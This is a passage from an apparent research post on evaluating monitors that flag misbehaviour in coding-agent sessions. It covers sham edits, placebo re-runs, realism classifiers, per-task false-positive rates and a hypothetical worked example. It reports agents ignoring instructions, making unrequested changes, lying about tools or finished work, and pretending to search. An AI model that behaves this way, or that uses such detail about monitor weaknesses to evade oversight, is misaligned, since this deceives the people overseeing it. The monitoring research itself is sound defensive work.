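| Re-run with simulated tools | Simulated, with some real ones | The agent, the code and past tool results | Errors on unusual actions |
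| Re-run in a restored environment | Real | The agent and the whole environment | Many sessions can't be restored |

For monitors that judge single actions, editing and cutting is probably good enough. For monitors that read whole sessions, the tester could restore as many hosts as the budget allows and simulate the tools for the rest. Processing perhaps 50 hosts both ways would show whether simulating the tools changes the TPR.

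### Sham edits

Any method of inserting misbehaviour into a trace leaves signs of editing. To test whether a monitor reacts to these signs, the tester can add sham edits, which are harmless insertions made in control traces by the same process. If the misbehaviour is deleting a folder the user never mentioned, the sham could be deleting a temporary folder the agent created. The same model should write both actions, with the same tool and at similar points in the session. A monitor that reacts to the editing will then flag the shams as well.

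In existing benchmarks for diagnosing failed agent runs, position alone often identifies the faulty step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that always blaming the last step is right between 67% and 96% of the time. The paper's own benchmark has the closest precedent for sham edits. It restores a failed run to an earlier step, replaces one action with a model's proposed repair and lets the agent continue. It also replays the agent's original action in the same way, as a "paired placebo". A repair's score is the success rate after the new action minus the success rate after the placebo, so the model gets no credit for failures that the agent would have fixed on a second try.

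A monitor's testbed could use both controls:

- In a placebo re-run, the tester restores the session and replays the original action. A higher rate of alarms than on untouched traces would mean that the re-running itself looks suspicious.
- In a sham edit, the tester also inserts a harmless action. A higher rate than on placebo re-runs would mean that the inserted content looks suspicious even when it is harmless.

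The TPR minus the alarm rate on sham edits then estimates how much of the TPR is due to the harm. Neither control belongs in the main FPR, since nobody makes sham edits in ordinary work. Someone also has to confirm that each sham edit is harmless in its session, preferably without seeing the monitor's score.

Controls don't remove giveaways that come from the choice of agent. In the part of *ReplayRCA* that tests live supervision, 18 of the 25 successful runs came from one model, which produced none of the failures. Canale and Soulis note that a model's style is visible in its traces. A monitor test should therefore use the same agent to continue the misbehaving, sham and placebo sessions.

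### Checking the result for realism

A tester can train a classifier to tell placebo re-runs from untouched traces, using different users for training and testing. The two groups differ only in the processing, so the classifier's AUROC should be close to 0.5. The same check on sham edits and misbehaving traces is harder to interpret, because the classifier might be detecting the misbehaviour itself.

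Ordinary text often fails this kind of check. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes a classifier for telling the real endings of documents, such as web pages and forum posts, from endings written by a language model. When the language model was trained on about 2,000 documents, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90 from the text alone. When the model was trained on nearly all of the available documents, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. A company with a large log may therefore be able to produce much more convincing insertions than an outsider with a small sample. However, these documents were not agent traces, and a low AUROC can also mean that the classifier was weak.

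The next check compares the testbed with the logs on how much the monitor's scores vary between and within types of task. Suppose that in the logs both variances are 1, as for the bug-fix monitor, and that the threshold of 3.29 gives an FPR of 1%. If the tester could restore only a few infrastructure sessions, the placebo re-runs might have a variance between types of only 0.4. Their total variance would then be 1.4 instead of 2, and the same threshold would flag only about 0.3% of the re-runs. The untouched negatives need this check too, because redaction or a limit on length can remove variety from real logs.

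Two sets of scores can have the same variance but different extremes, so the tester should also compare the testbed's highest benign scores with those in a fresh sample of logs, for example at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. A set of 6,000 traces has about 60 above the 99th percentile but only about six above the 99.9th, so it can't support claims about much stricter thresholds.

### What to report

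A single FPR and TPR would hide most of what such a test can reveal. A useful report would include:

- the FPR for each type of task, and the overall FPR for at least one other mix of tasks;
- the TPR for each level of severity at a stated low FPR;
- intervals from resampling whole users, with the threshold recalculated each time;
- the FPR under several assumed rates of misbehaviour among the negatives;
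- the share of sham edits and placebo re-runs that the monitor flagged;
- the number of attempted and successful restorations for each type of task.

The assumed rate of misbehaviour depends on what the monitor is meant to catch. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for correcting coding agents as they work, reports that the system detected misbehaviour in 29.2% of about 42,800 production traces. Most of this was mundane, such as ignoring an instruction (16.0% of traces) or failing to call a tool correctly (14.0%). These traces belong among the negatives in a test of a monitor for serious misbehaviour. But the system found unrequested changes in 6.6% of traces, and some companies would want an alarm for those.

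### A hypothetical example

A company wants a monitor to read its coding agent's sessions and send suspicious ones to reviewers. The numbers here are invented. The log for the past quarter has 200,000 sessions from 1,200 users. Routine edits make up 80% of sessions, infrastructure work 15% and authorised security work 5%.

The tester assigns 600 users to calibration and 600 to testing, then draws 2,000 sessions of each type from each group. The tester weights the calibration sessions to restore the real mix of types, then sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the weighted sessions exceed.

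On the untouched test sessions, the monitor flags 8 of the routine edits, 44 of the infrastructure sessions and 160 of the security sessions. The weighted FPR is

0.80 × 0.4% + 0.15 × 2.2% + 0.05 × 8.0% = 1.05%,

or about 2,100 false alarms a quarter. A testbed of routine edits would have predicted 800.

To find hosts, the tester draws another 1,000 sessions from the test users, keeping the real mix of session types. The company can restore 650 of the 800 routine edits, 80 of the 150 infrastructure sessions and 20 of the 50 security sessions. The tester randomly divides these 750 hosts into five groups of 150: placebo re-runs, sham edits, and mild, moderate and severe misbehaviour. The monitor flags 2 of the placebo re-runs, 6 of the sham edits, and 33 of the mild, 87 of the moderate and 132 of the severe cases.

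The last step is to allow for misbehaviour among the negatives. If a share c of them contains misbehaviour, which the monitor catches at the same rate as the moderate insertions, then

FPR = (measured FPR − c × 58%) / (1 − c).

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on routine edits | 0.4% | 0.1–0.9% |
| FPR on infrastructure work | 2.2% | 1.2–3.6% |
| FPR on security work | 8.0% | 5.1–11.8% |
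| **Overall FPR, this company** | **1.05%** | **0.7–1.6%** |
| Overall FPR for a mix of 50%, 30% and 20% | 2.46% | 1.8–3.3% |
| Overall FPR if c is 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Overall FPR if c is 0.5% | 0.76% | 0.4–1.3% |
| Placebo re-runs flagged | 1.3% | 0.2–4.7% |
| Sham edits flagged | 4.0% | 1.5–8.5% |
| TPR, mild misbehaviour | 22% | 15–30% |
| TPR, moderate misbehaviour | 58% | 49–67% |
| TPR, severe misbehaviour | 88% | 81–93% |

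The intervals come from resampling users, except for the two control groups, which had so few alarms that binomial intervals are safer. Treating the negatives as independent would have narrowed the interval for the overall FPR to 0.8%–1.3%.

The re-running doesn't seem to have caused many alarms, although 150 placebos are too few to rule out a rate of almost 5%. The monitor flagged six shams and two placebos, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the 4% rate for shams is accurate, about 18 of the 22 percentage points for mild misbehaviour are due to the harm and the rest to the insertion.

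The company's reviewers could read all 212 alarms on the negatives and replace the assumed values of c with a count. The assumptions would still matter for any alarms the reviewers disagreed on. A harder problem to fix is that infrastructure and security sessions make up 20% of the log but only 13% of the restored hosts. The tester can correct for this with weights, but 20 security sessions spread over five groups provide very little evidence about misbehaviour during security work. Simulating the tools for the 250 hosts that the company couldn't restore would help.

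### Tasks and models that the logs lack

Logs contain only past work, so if the company lets its agent start issuing refunds next year, this year's sessions won't show how often the monitor will flag a legitimate refund. Schreck and colleagues note that a parametric simulation, unlike a plasmode, can produce rare or extreme scenarios at will.

The design can therefore include a parametric arm, a set of synthetic sessions for work that the logs lack. The environment in *ReplayRCA* would suit the refund example. It simulates an online retailer's back office, generates new tasks at six levels of difficulty and can restore any earlier state exactly. The tester should report the synthetic results separately and combine them with the other results only under a stated assumption. If the monitor flagged 6% of harmless synthetic refund sessions and refunds were to make up 10% of the company's work,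 the overall FPR would rise from 1.05% to about 1.5%. If the true rate on refunds were twice as high, the overall FPR would be about 2.1%. The company could use the difference to judge roughly how much an unrealistic simulation might distort its estimate.

Logs also come from today's models, but the tester can rerun the logged sessions with a new agent before its release. Williams and colleagues did this with chat conversations. They used conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. The rates of 11 kinds of misbehaviour changed by at least half, and for eight of these the prediction was closer than assuming no change. Across all 20, the predictions were no closer on average than that assumption.

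Their errors came more from differences between the simulation and the live system than from the old conversations. The largest error was a factor of 21, for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. With a perfect simulation, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the reuse of old logs, but the team predicted a model's behaviour rather than a monitor's false alarms, and only one response at a time. A company would still need a fresh audit after release.

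### Testing without access to private logs

Most outside researchers can't get a company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute. They had recent OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private traffic. The predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average, although the conversations were two to three years old.

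For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Public chat data are therefore a poor basis for testing agent monitors. Public coding logs should be better, but nobody has compared a monitor's false positive rate on them with its rate on a company's private traffic.

Sheahan and Carroll ask AI companies to validate public datasets against private ones. For monitors this could be fairly simple. A company would run the same monitor, at the same threshold, on a public log and one of its own, and publish both false positive rates for each type of task. Outsiders could then judge how far to trust their own results on the public log. Outsiders could also write the whole test, including the insertions and the shams, and have the company run it on private sessions and return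 only the final table. An independent reviewer would still have to audit some of the alarms.
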